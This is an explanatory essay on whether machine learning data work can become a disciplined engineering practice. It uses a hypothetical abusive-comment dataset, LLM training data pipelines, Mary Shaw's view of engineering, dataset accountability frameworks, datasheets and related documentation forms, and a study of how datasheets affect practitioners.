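# Can data work for machine learning become a disciplined engineering practice?

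## How machine learning datasets are made, and who makes them

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples that people assemble so that software can find patterns in them. An engineer supplies these examples instead of writing out rules, as in ordinary programming, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a large mathematical formula until its outputs match the ones the engineer wants. The finished formula is the model. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots all use models, and people have collected, selected, labelled and cleaned many examples for each model. Data work means these tasks, plus documenting and maintaining the data afterwards.

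Hardt and Recht (2021) observe that theoretical machine learning courses tend to leave out how people collect and construct data. Their textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, devotes a chapter to datasets.

### Labels, and the three uses of data

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog or "abusive" for a comment. The people who attach labels are called annotators. A team's ground truth is the set of labels it treats as correct when it trains or tests a model. For many tasks, ground truth is the label that most annotators chose for each example, so it can be wrong.

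Engineers normally divide a labelled dataset into training, validation and test data. Ciston's *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* compares these to a student's study guide, practice tests and final exam. The algorithm adjusts the model on the training data. The engineers then try several versions of the model on the validation data and keep the one that does best. Its validation score may overstate how good it is, because it may have come out ahead partly by luck. So the engineers run the finished model on the test data, which they haven't used to build it. If copies of the test examples have slipped into the training data, the test score is a poor measure of how well the model handles new examples.

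Ground truth labels can also be wrong. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 machine learning practitioners for *The Grind for Good Data*. Some of them routinely looked for cases where the model disagreed with the ground truth, and sometimes found that the model was right.

### Twenty thousand comments

In a hypothetical project, a social media platform wants a model that spots abusive comments, so it commissions a dataset of 20,000 user comments from an outside contractor. Five annotators will label each comment "abusive" or "not abusive". A small team at the platform, called the dataset creator, decides what the dataset will contain and how the contractor will make it. Engineers at the platform select the comments, and later clean the data and train the model. A project manager at the contractor recruits the annotators, trains them and answers their questions.

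Real projects look much like this. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, obtained five judgments on each of 80,000 tweets. Cha and colleagues sorted their interviewees' accounts into six steps and 14 tasks, from working out what a product needs to maintaining the model after launch. All the interviewees described going back to redo earlier steps.

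The commissioning team starts with a request that already contains an implicit decision about whether the model will delete comments by itself or queue them for human moderators. If the model deletes comments, a false alarm silences a user, but if it only queues them, missing a threat is the worse mistake. One practitioner in the interview study faced a similar choice with a model for finding defects in manufactured products, and he tuned his tests to avoid missed defects because those cost his customers more. The platform's team might make its decision in a meeting. That decision will affect which comments everyone afterwards counts as threats, but the finished dataset will not record it.

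Next, somebody has to choose the comments. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 public datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* and estimated that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online traffic, depending on the community. At 1%, a random sample of 20,000 comments would contain about 200 abusive ones, which is not much to train on. Engineers therefore add comments that are more likely to be abusive. Founta and colleagues combined about 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 that had a strongly negative sentiment score and contained at least one word from a dictionary of offensive terms. Annotators judged about 4% of the random tweets abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of the added ones. Across the 63 datasets in the review, the average share of abusive content was 36.7%.

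Selecting posts with a list of swear words finds abuse that contains those words but misses insults that are misspelled or politely phrased. A search that starts from particular users can fill a dataset with posts from only a few people. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an analysis of one heavily used dataset, which found that two accounts had written 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A model could score well on that dataset by recognising the style of three accounts. In the platform's project, the important decision is which words go on the list, and the list is probably kept in one engineer's script.

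The annotators then need written instructions. Founta and colleagues began with five overlapping labels for bad behaviour (offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying) and tested them on 300 tweets. They then collected ten to twenty more judgments on each of 88 tweets that annotators had marked as inappropriate, and found that people could not reliably tell the labels apart. They dropped cyberbullying and merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label. In the next trial, at least four annotators in five agreed on almost 70% of the tweets, though the task had also become easier.

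With only two labels, the platform's team has to put all these distinctions into the guidelines. These have to cover sarcasm, for example, and users who swear at a bully in defence of the victim, a case that *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) reports from real comment threads. No first draft covers everything, and practitioners in the interview study said that annotators often find such cases midway. Suppose an annotator asks about sarcastic compliments when 9,000 comments are already done, and the project manager replies in a chat message that they count as abusive. Unless someone records the date of the message or rechecks the earlier comments, the dataset mixes two meanings of "abusive". Later users may not see even the original guidelines, since 27 of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed came without them and another 20 gave only a brief summary.

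Labels depend a good deal on who assigns them. Founta and colleagues recruited annotators through a crowdsourcing site, at a starting rate of five cents for a batch of ten English tweets. Of these annotators, 48% were from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* instead used 17 psychology students, trained with definitions and borderline examples, who marked 27.5% of the comments abusive. The two projects used different texts, so comparing their totals would not reveal how much the choice of annotators affected the labels. In the invented project, the contractor chooses the annotators, and the platform may never learn where they live or what they know of its users' slang.

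The contractor now returns 100,000 judgments, and an engineer has to boil them down to 20,000 labels. Imagine that the votes fall like this:

| Votes for "abusive" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 14,000 |

Under majority rule, 2,000 comments count as abusive. With the same comments and the same annotators' opinions, the count is 6,000 if one vote is enough and 400 if the vote must be unanimous. Majority rule is common, but *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a hate speech dataset whose creators counted a statement as hateful if even one annotator did. Close votes are also common. In the 80,000-tweet project, at least four of the five annotators agreed on about 56% of tweets. On 7.5%, the winning label had only two votes, with four labels to choose from.

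Cleaning happens both before and after labelling. Founta and colleagues removed spam, retweets that added nothing, tweets with hardly any text and tweets in other languages. These steps are all sensible, and they all involve judgment. As Ciston points out about outliers, someone must decide what is normal before calling an example abnormal. If an engineer on the comments project runs a standard English-only filter, it may remove comments that switch between English and Spanish, along with any abuse they contain, and the number removed will depend on the filter's threshold.

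Before releasing the dataset, the team chooses whether to publish all five votes or only the merged label. It may also choose to publish only the comments' identification numbers, which other researchers use to fetch the text from the platform. Vidgen and Derczynski note that a dataset published this way shrinks and its makeup changes, because users and moderators delete posts, abusive ones faster than the rest. By one estimate they cite, a dataset lost more than 60% of its content within a year.

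Other people then reuse the data for new purposes. *CrowdCounter* (2024) took abusive posts from an existing hate speech dataset so that annotators could write replies to them. It discarded every post that two or more of the original annotators had called normal, which was possible only because the earlier team had released each annotator's vote. It also kept only posts from the platform Gab, because Twitter had tightened its rules on sharing data. This left 7,474 posts, of which about 1,325 were drawn at random. Anyone who trains a model on the result depends on decisions made by two teams with different aims.

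### The data of large language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The correct answer is whichever token comes next, so the text already contains the labels. Hardt and Recht call this approach self-supervision. This stage needs no annotators, and there would be too much text for them to label anyway.

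*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the process, since the team released its training data along with its models. The engineers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies reduced this to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number.

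Another program then scored the remaining text for quality. Engineers had trained it to distinguish between two sets of text. The set labelled good consisted of instruction data, chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the other was a sample of ordinary web text. "Quality" therefore means resemblance to the good set, and a fine poem might well score badly. To decide how much of each source to use, the team trained many small models on different mixtures, scored them on a set of benchmark tasks and calculated which mixture should do best. The people who chose those tasks therefore had a large influence on the final mix, which was 76% web pages and nearly 14% academic PDFs. The team repeated mathematical web pages, so the mix contains more than four times as many tokens of them as the team had collected, and reduced the encyclopedia text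 by about a third.

Other developers define quality differently. For the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025), people annotated documents by hand and engineers trained a filter on their judgments. For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a language model from the Qwen family rated documents for educational value and toxicity, and engineers trained small classifiers to predict its ratings. The best classifier matched the ratings for educational value only roughly, scoring 0.57 out of 1 with five grades and 0.79 when the grades were reduced to two. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which trained a model on 20.7 trillion tokens, also built filters from Qwen models. In such pipelines, engineers choose the rating model, write its instructions and set the cut-off, but nobody reads more than a small fraction of the documents that go in or come out.

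Web text is only part of the supply of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, archives and other non-public material accessed through partnerships, private datasets from unnamed third parties, and conversations of ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to their privacy settings. Publishers and data brokers have usually selected what goes into licensed and private collections, for their own reasons, before the model developer's engineers select from them.

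People come back into the process after the first round of training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Their main jobs are writing example answers for the system to imitate and judging answers that the model produces. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes a model producing several responses to one prompt, which human reviewers judge for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A second round of training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer the reviewers preferred. These ratings are labels, much like "abusive", and they too depend on the instructions and on who is reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that the company finds such workers through data work platforms, and OpenAI reports that it and its vendors worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. The instructions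 given to workers rarely become public. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes an exception, a spreadsheet found in an open online folder and reportedly made by the contractor Surge AI. It listed the websites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers.

The remaining ingredient is synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates. Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning after their first training stage, along with question-and-answer and chat examples they had held back until then. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models it does not name to generate material for GPT-6 Astra. Engineers decide what to ask for and which outputs to keep. But the generating model was also trained on data, so the decisions of the people who annotated and filtered that data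 can indirectly affect the new model.

### What the user cannot see

A person whose comment disappears from the platform cannot look up the word list, the chat message about sarcasm or the three-vote threshold, and the engineer who trained the model may know of only one of them. For the largest models, outsiders often cannot even find out which documents were in the training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviewed AI developers' public descriptions of their training data and found that most developers who used Common Crawl did not say which version, and that none named the specific websites they had crawled.

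The people who build a dataset make choices that affect how a model behaves. The model's users cannot see those choices but have to live with the results. Much of the raw material is human judgment about things like sarcasm, so it is an open question how far data work can become a disciplined engineering practice, with documentation, quality tests, audit trails and people accountable for the outcome.

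## What it would mean for data work to be engineering

Whether data work could become engineering depends on what counts as engineering, and the definition has to exclude some careful work. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has asked the same question about software for decades. In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (1990), she concluded that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one.

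In a later talk, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Shaw defined engineering as creating cost-effective solutions to practical problems by applying codified knowledge, and building things in the service of mankind. Codified knowledge is written down and organised so that others can apply it, such as a table of the loads that steel beams will bear. It need not be scientific. InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report on one of Shaw's talks, explains that engineers rely on experience where they have no established science. Shaw adds that engineers must make trade-offs because their time, money and knowledge are limited, and that they can consult reference works and analyse a design to predict how the finished product will behave.

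A craftsman may make something as good as an engineer does, but the skill stays with the craftsman. Engineering, in Shaw's words, "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". Engineering differs from science in its aim. A scientist who studies online abuse might want to know why people insult strangers. The platform that commissioned 20,000 labelled comments wants a model that finds insults on its own site, by a certain date and within a budget.

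### From craft to profession

Shaw's 1990 paper looked at how older fields became engineering. Gibbs's *Scientific American* article *Software's Chronic Crisis* (1994) sets out the stages she identified. In the craft stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs work by intuition and brute force, and what they know spreads slowly and casually. In the commercial stage, skilled workers follow established procedures, watch their costs and make things to sell. In the last stage, professional engineering, educated practitioners use theory and analysis to build things nobody could build before.

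According to McConnell's *Art, Science, and Engineering* (2001), the last step begins when commercial producers run into problems that they can't solve by trial and error. If enough money is at stake, a science of those problems develops, and once its theories are good enough to help the producers, professional engineering emerges.

Shaw's main example is bridges. Roman builders learned from collapses and repairs, and did not use mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape. Later builders applied rules of thumb about proportions to longer and lighter spans and to new materials such as cast iron. Meanwhile, mathematicians and physicists worked out how forces combine and how beams bend, and by about 1850 engineers could formally analyse a bridge's structure. For simple bridges with spans of 18 to 200 feet, Pennsylvania's transport department now requires its engineers to use software that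 takes the design from the statement of the problem to the finished drawings.

The comments project is somewhere between craft and commerce. The contractor sells labelling and has procedures for it. But one engineer at the platform made up the swear-word list, and she had no handbook where she could look up how much abuse such a list misses. Some data work is further along. For example, the Olmo 3 team tried out data mixtures on small models, which is close to analysing a design before building it.

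Shaw told Gibbs that mature fields put proven solutions in handbooks so that novices can handle routine designs and the most talented people are free for the hard ones. Annotation guidelines are an obvious candidate for such a handbook. Founta and colleagues needed several trials to find labels that annotators could tell apart, and a platform that writes its guidelines from scratch may pay to repeat that work.

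### The argument that datasets are engineered

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, all then at Google, argue in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) that making a dataset is already a form of engineering, and that the people who do it should adopt the practices of software engineers.

They begin by claiming that datasets are infrastructure. Like a water main, a dataset is shared, other work depends on it, and people stop noticing it until it breaks. Researchers win prizes for better algorithms on benchmark datasets, the standard test sets of the field, and treat the datasets as fixed. Since nobody competes on the dataset, nobody has much reason to document it, and poor documentation makes building it look even less important. This explains well why data work gets neglected. It does less to show that data work is engineering, because a language such as English is also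 shared, depended on and taken for granted, even though nobody engineered it.

The claim about purpose matters more. Hutchinson and colleagues write that the aim of science is to know that something is true, while the aim of engineering is to know how to achieve a goal. Developers design datasets for particular uses, so a dataset should be judged by whether it serves its use. A set of comments may work well for a model that queues comments for moderators but poorly for one that deletes them. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that some datasets serve science, but most machine learning datasets exist to help people build or compare systems.

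They also describe datasets as models of reality, just as a civil engineer's calculations model a bridge. Such a model keeps some features and leaves out others, so engineers test it before they rely on it. The 20,000 comments stand in for everything users will write on the platform next year. Hutchinson and colleagues quote a complaint from structural engineering that designers rarely find out how well their models represented the finished structure, and they suspect the same is true of dataset creators.

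They also claim that dataset making is iterative and political. Teams redefine the problem as they go, because their goals and circumstances change and their assumptions turn out to be false. Their choices also favour some people over others. If annotators mark a dialect word as abusive, for example, the model will silence people who use it harmlessly. Both claims are true, but they are equally true of town planning and of writing a school curriculum, so they can't establish that data work is engineering. They are more useful for answering the objection that data work is too messy and too full of value judgments to count as engineering.

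Hutchinson and colleagues take four cultures from a history of programming and find each of them in machine learning. Mathematical culture values proof and prefers problems that are easy to measure. Hacker culture admires brilliant individuals who move fast and fix errors as they come up. Managerial culture relies on teams with clear responsibilities and shared documents. Engineering culture uses reliable tools and measures errors. Hutchinson and colleagues blame hacker culture for the low status of slow, cooperative data work, and they want more managerial culture. So a field that resembles software can pick up software's bad habits as well as its good ones.

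Even the line between engineering and science is open to dispute. *Four Traditions Revisited* (2026), a blog post about a similar division of computing into traditions, argues that the scientific and engineering traditions are nearly identical in practice, since both try to make software development as disciplined as chemical or electrical engineering. The post favors adding a humanist tradition instead, concerned with values and with how people use computing. A dataset about abuse seems to need this tradition as much as any of the others.

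### Five stages and five documents

The practical part of the proposal doesn't depend on the argument about definitions. Hutchinson and colleagues divide dataset development into requirements analysis, design, implementation, testing and maintenance, as software teams often divide their work. At each stage, someone is responsible for keeping a document. The stages form a cycle, so a bad test result may send the team back to the requirements. For the comments project, one line of each document might read as follows.

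| Document | Who is involved | A line from the comments project |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer | "The model will queue comments for moderators and delete nothing. At least 300 of the comments labelled abusive must contain no word from the swear-word list." |
| Design document | Design owner, subject experts, reviewer | "We will take 8,000 comments at random, 8,000 that match the word list, and 4,000 that users reported and that match no listed word. We assume that one in ten of the reported comments is abusive." |
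| Implementation diary | Implementation owner, annotators | "14 May: sarcastic compliments count as abusive, because moderators want to see them. Annotators will recheck the first 9,000 comments." |
| Testing report | Data scientist, adversarial tester | "Abusive comments with no listed word: 260. Required: 300. Fail." |
| Maintenance plan | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data | "Every six months, five annotators will label 500 new comments, so that we can see whether insults have changed." |

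The requirements owner first asks whether the problem needs data at all. If it does, the owner writes down who will use the dataset, whom its use will affect, and what might happen if somebody uses it for another purpose. Different groups will want different things. At the platform, moderators would like a short queue, while the staff who handle threats would like to see every possible threat. Hutchinson and colleagues want the team to record such conflicts and how it settled them. They expect trouble at this stage because developers like to start collecting right away, and stakeholders may bend the requirements to fit a dataset they already have.

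Requirements cover what the team needs and why, and the design covers how the team will get it. The authors use the analogy of a program that sorts a list. The requirement is that the list comes out sorted, and the choice of sorting method is a design decision.

Keeping the requirement separate from the design lets a reviewer check one against the other. Suppose the first draft of the design had called for 10,000 random comments and 10,000 that matched the word list. Every comment in the matching half contains a listed word, so any abusive comments without one have to come from the random half. If 1% of ordinary comments are abusive, the random half contains about 100 abusive comments, and the requirement is 300. A reviewer could reject the draft on this arithmetic before the platform paid for any labels. This is a small example of what Shaw means by predicting a product's properties from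 its design.

The implementation diary is like the comments programmers leave in their code. Logs often show what people did, so the diary is mainly for recording why. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest building the diary into the labelling tools, or blocking each decision until someone has justified it in writing. The project manager's chat message about sarcasm would then have a date and a reason, and the next engineer could find it.

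There are two main kinds of testing. In requirements testing, a data scientist compares the dataset with the specification. In adversarial testing, somebody looks for harm that nobody had thought of, for instance by pasting comments into a search engine to see whether the results reveal the commenters' names. The failed test in the table would be easy to diagnose. If 40 of the 260 comments came from the random sample, the other 220 came from the 4,000 reported ones, or about one in eighteen. The design document assumed one in ten, so the team can see which assumption was wrong.

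Maintaining a dataset includes fixing errors, keeping up with changes in the world and preventing problems. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team can't afford to create a dataset if it can neither pay to maintain it nor accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained. They note that money for building infrastructure is often easier to find than money for maintaining it.

Together the documents form a record of the project. The team could later use it to fill in a datasheet, the standard questionnaire about a dataset that its creators complete for users.

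### Data as science and data as engineering

Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021) draw a similar conclusion from the history of software in *Data Excellence for AI*. They argue that software developers learned the value of care from decades of catastrophic failures, and responded with code reviews, coding conventions, debugging tools, and incentives that put quality control ahead of a hasty release. Data work has no comparable framework, and Aroyo and colleagues expect similar catastrophes without one. They ask for datasets that people can maintain over time, that give consistent results when somebody repeats the collection (reliability), that represent the phenomenon accurately and fully (fidelity), and that help to explain it (validity).

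Their paper is not an independent second opinion, though, because it reports on a 2020 workshop where Ben Hutchinson, an invited speaker, presented his team's framework.

Workshop participants disagreed about the analogy itself. They found it useful to think of data work both as engineering and as science, but the two "possibly point into different directions". Engineering is driven by goals and is stronger in industry, with more practice and less theory, while science is driven by curiosity and is stronger in universities. Those who thought of data work as engineering asked how to write data requirements that are consistent, repeatable and clear to other people. Those who thought of it as science asked what to do about data collection that nobody can reproduce, and how to measure a model's performance on the real task instead of on the benchmark.

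A dataset can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Suppose a second contractor labels the same 20,000 comments with the same guidelines and finds 3,500 abusive, where the first found 2,000. The platform's moderators may still be happy with their queue, but the platform should not announce that 10% of the sampled comments are abusive. Aroyo and colleagues warn that irreproducible data let people draw whatever conclusions they like while appearing to follow the evidence.

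On Shaw's account, engineers can't leave this problem to the scientists for long. Nobody can write a useful handbook entry on how to label abuse if the same instructions lead to 2,000 comments being labeled abusive in one place and 3,500 in another. Hutchinson and colleagues also say that good engineering draws on the relevant science, including social science.

### Will software practices transfer?

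Even if making datasets is engineering, the practices of software engineers may not work for it. Practices differ between engineering fields. Chemical engineers, for example, build pilot plants, which data teams don't need. A software practice will transfer if data teams have the problem it solves and if the conditions that make it work for software also hold for data.

Writing down reasons for decisions should transfer easily, since people forget things and change jobs in both fields. Automated testing is harder to transfer. Andrea Olgiati, a speaker at the 2020 workshop, proposed checking that labels have both the right format and the right meaning. A program can easily confirm that every label is either "abusive" or "not abusive", but it's harder to check that the comments labelled "abusive" are abusive, and a wrong label doesn't crash anything. Aroyo and colleagues cite research that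 found discovering, managing and versioning data to be much more complex than the equivalent work in ordinary software engineering.

The record of software engineering is another reason for caution. By 1994, Gibbs reports, assessors had graded 261 organisations on a five-level scale devised by the Software Engineering Institute, a military-funded think tank. About 75% were at the lowest level, with no formal process and no measurements of their work. Only two groups had reached the highest level. One wrote the space shuttle's on-board software and could reliably predict how many bugs would turn up in each new version.

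Discipline did seem to save money for those who tried it. A division of the defence company Raytheon failed the assessment, then began spending $1 million a year on inspections, testing guidelines and training. It calculated that each dollar it spent saved $7.80 in rework. This is one company's estimate of its own success, but advocates of disciplined data work would need figures like it. Hutchinson and colleagues argue mainly by analogy, and call for more empirical studies of the costs and benefits of documenting data.

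More than two decades after the Raytheon programme began, Shaw still thought software was "not there yet", according to InfoQ. She said better development methods had brought order to commercial projects but had not supplied the codified knowledge that engineering needs. The five documents are methods of this kind. They could turn a craft project into a well-run commercial one, but a team could complete all five perfectly and still not know how many annotators it needs to get a stable label for sarcasm.

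A critic could also object that data, unlike software, often have no specification. Anyone can check whether a list is sorted by reading it, but checking whether a comment is abusive takes the same kind of judgment that the annotators made, and the checker may disagree with them.

Software requirements are less tidy than this contrast suggests. Gibbs describes the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport, whose planners ordered $20 million worth of design changes long after construction had begun. Even a perfect match with the specification doesn't guarantee that software will work. Developers at GEC Alsthom used mathematical proofs to show that their control software for French trains matched its specification, but they still ran ordinary tests, partly because a proof can't show that the software will cope with surprises in the real world.

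A test can also be useful without a pass mark. Hutchinson and colleagues would prefer tests that a dataset either passes or fails, but they think other results can still flag problems and lead a team to rewrite its requirements. In the vote counts imagined for the comments project, 1,000 of the 2,000 comments labelled abusive received that label by three votes to two. No rule makes that a failure, but with half of its abusive examples disputed, the team should read some of the disputed ones before training a model to treat all 2,000 alike.

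This reply has limits, because users may still disagree about abuse after everyone has explained what they mean. Denver's planners kept changing their minds, but everyone could agree on whether a suitcase had arrived. The platform can choose a definition of abuse, publish it and test whether the labels follow it, but those tests can't show that it chose the right definition.

Hutchinson and colleagues concede that once a team has shared a dataset, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. If a user asks the platform to remove her comment, the maintainer can delete it from the platform's files but not from the laptop of a researcher who has downloaded the dataset. Software is just as easy to copy, but its makers can often send out a corrected version. Where they can't, they have to be more careful beforehand. Shaw gave Gibbs the example of a computer inside a light switch, whose software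 has to be right the first time because nobody will be able to update it.

For datasets, this is an argument for more testing before release. Hutchinson and colleagues also recommend tightly controlling sharing wherever people need to be able to contest the data, and using permanent repositories that give different users different levels of access. These measures make it harder for outsiders to check or reuse the data, because they can't freely download it, and don't affect copies already in circulation.

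### Six tests

A profession needs more than good documents. *The profession of engineering* (Davis, 1998) describes how engineering once admitted people for their connection with large construction projects or practical inventions, but gradually came to require a certain kind of knowledge, now usually shown by a degree, and a commitment to use it according to a code of ethics. Software has been slower to make this change. Parnas, in *Software Engineering Programs Are Not Computer Science Programs*, observes that computer science students usually take just one course called "Software Engineering". Dataset development has even less of a place in the curriculum, and Hutchinson and colleagues compare its absence to teaching programmers nothing about data structures, the basic ways of organising information in a program.

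Data work is disciplined engineering to the extent that it passes six tests:

1. Requirements come first. Before anyone collects data, the team writes down what the dataset is for and what it must contain. A purpose that somebody writes afterwards to fit the finished data doesn't count.
2. People record their decisions. The record includes the reasons and the rejected alternatives, and people make it at the time.
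3. The dataset can fail. The team states in advance which results would make it repair the dataset, restrict its use or abandon it.
4. Others can trace the work. Starting from a single label, an outsider can find out where the comment came from, which version of the guidelines applied and what happened to the label afterwards.
5. Named people answer for the result. Each stage has an owner with the authority and the budget to fix what goes wrong, and somebody else can call that owner to account.
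6. Practitioners share standards and train in them. An annotator or engineer who moves to another company finds familiar methods there, and can look up how others solved a routine problem.

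## Datasheets and other forms for documenting a dataset

A capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, comes with a short document called a datasheet, which lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In simple circuit calculations all capacitors behave alike, but real ones have flaws that are harmless in one circuit and serious in another, so engineers read the datasheet before choosing one. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every machine learning dataset come with a similar document. They circulated a first draft in March 2018, and a journal published the final version in December 2021.

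The comparison with electronic components explains well why datasets need documentation, since people who build a dataset into a product often didn't make it and can't find its flaws by glancing at a few examples. It describes the contents of that documentation less well. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets standards for how manufacturers make and test components, so an engineer can compare two suppliers' figures. Gebru and colleagues offer no equivalent tests for datasets, and they don't intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains, so readers have to decide how far to believe the creators' account.

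### The questions in a datasheet

The datasheet by Gebru and colleagues has about fifty questions in seven groups, which run from the reasons for making a dataset to its maintenance. The table shows one question from each group, slightly shortened, with answers the team behind the 20,000 comments might give.

| Group | Question | Answer for the comments dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? | "To train a model that queues possibly abusive comments for moderators. It will delete nothing." |
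| Composition | Does the dataset show how individual items are related? | "No. We removed all user names and account numbers." |
| Collection process | Who took part, and what were they paid? | "Two of our engineers, on salary, and the contractor's annotators. We do not know what the contractor pays them." |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did you save the raw data? | "Yes. We kept all five votes on each comment, and the comments that the English-only filter removed." |
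| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | "Estimating how common abuse is on the platform, because we added comments that were likely to be abusive." |
| Distribution | Will outsiders get it? | "Yes, university researchers who sign an agreement." |
| Maintenance | Will you update it? | "Every six months, with 500 newly labelled comments." |

Removing names, as described in the answer about composition, protects users but also prevents anyone from telling which comments have the same author. Suppose one man wrote 300 of the 2,000 abusive comments, and the engineers set aside a random fifth of the dataset as test data. About 60 of his comments would end up in the test data and about 240 in the data used to build the model. The model may then score well because it has learned how he writes.

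An engineer can fix this by replacing each user's name with a random number and keeping all of that user's comments on the same side of the split. This takes a few minutes if she sees the question before she deletes the names. It is much harder a year later, when some users have deleted their comments or closed their accounts. This is why Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and to answer each group of questions during the stage of work it covers.

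Gebru and colleagues refined the datasheet questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early draft had a separate section on law and ethics, but the teams tended to avoid it, so the questions were moved into the sections on the relevant stages of a dataset's lifecycle. On the advice of lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts an engineer can report without interpreting the law, such as whether users consented.

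Honest answers can be awkward. For example, the platform has admitted that it doesn't know what its annotators earn, and a journalist might ask why. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time to write and may expose a company to legal risk, though they believe the benefits are much greater.

### What other forms add

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements (2018) for language datasets. A data statement describes the people whose language is in the dataset and the people who labelled it, with details such as age, region and native language. If most of the writers are teenagers in Glasgow and the annotators are retired teachers in Ohio, a reader can guess that some friendly insults are mislabelled. A datasheet can include this information, but its questions are general, so the people filling it in may leave it out.

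The dataset nutrition label takes its name from the panel on food packets. Its first version, also from 2018, relied heavily on statistics that software computes from the data. For the comments, these could include the number of votes of each kind and how often a listed swear word appears in a comment labelled "abusive". Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) write in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* that the second version is for data scientists looking for a dataset. This version has alerts about licence restrictions and possible harms, and takes some of its questions from datasheets.

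Google's Data Cards are meant to make documentation easier to read. For *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at a large technology company on cards for 22 datasets, and combined the recurring questions into a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. They also held workshops with 30 of the company's experts, who couldn't name an example of excellent documentation but quickly came up with bad ones.

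The rows of a Data Card cover different themes, and the detail increases from left to right. A lawyer reviewing the comments dataset could read only "five annotators, majority vote", while an engineer could read on to the vote counts and follow a link to the guidelines. Pushkarna and colleagues intend the cards for people who review a dataset or decide whether and how to use it. They recommend a different kind of document for users of the finished product, such as someone who wants to know why her comment disappeared.

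Some forms cover one part of the work in more depth. CrowdWorkSheets (2022), by Mark Díaz and colleagues, is about annotation. Its questions cover how a team wrote the task, chose and paid the annotators, and handled their disagreements. The comments team would have to explain why it wanted five annotators and what it knew about them. Other forms adapt the datasheet to particular fields, such as *Healthsheet* (2022) for medical data and *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets* (2023), which adds questions on matters such as dialect. Longer forms catch more but take more work to fill in.

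### Do datasheets help their readers?

Teams document datasets for three purposes. Answering a form's questions may make the creators reconsider what they are doing. The answers may help other people judge whether the data suit their own project. A team may also just want to organize records scattered across old emails, slides and scripts. A form can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so we need separate evidence of how well it serves each.

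The best experiment on readers of datasheets is Karen Boyd's, published as a paper in 2021 and described in full in her dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). She gave 23 people who work with machine learning, including some students, about 25 minutes to plan a project while thinking aloud. The project was for a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Boyd supplied 171 training photographs and deliberately chose mostly white and male faces. She randomly assigned 11 of the participants to receive a datasheet as well.

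While working on their plans, seven of those 11 raised an ethical problem, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. The difference is large, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect, and the 11 people across both groups who raised a problem would have done so anyway, random assignment would still have put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The gap also narrowed during Boyd's interviews. Before she asked directly about ethics, her general questions about the plans prompted one more participant with a datasheet and three more without one to raise a problem, bringing the totals to eight of 11 and seven of 12.

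The recordings are better evidence that the effect was real. Four participants raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. Another, who had joked about not caring about several of the answers, said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading the admission that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. Technical passages, such as those on how the creators had selected the photographs, prompted half of the problems that participants noticed while reading. A plain description of the data can therefore raise ethical questions even without mentioning ethics.

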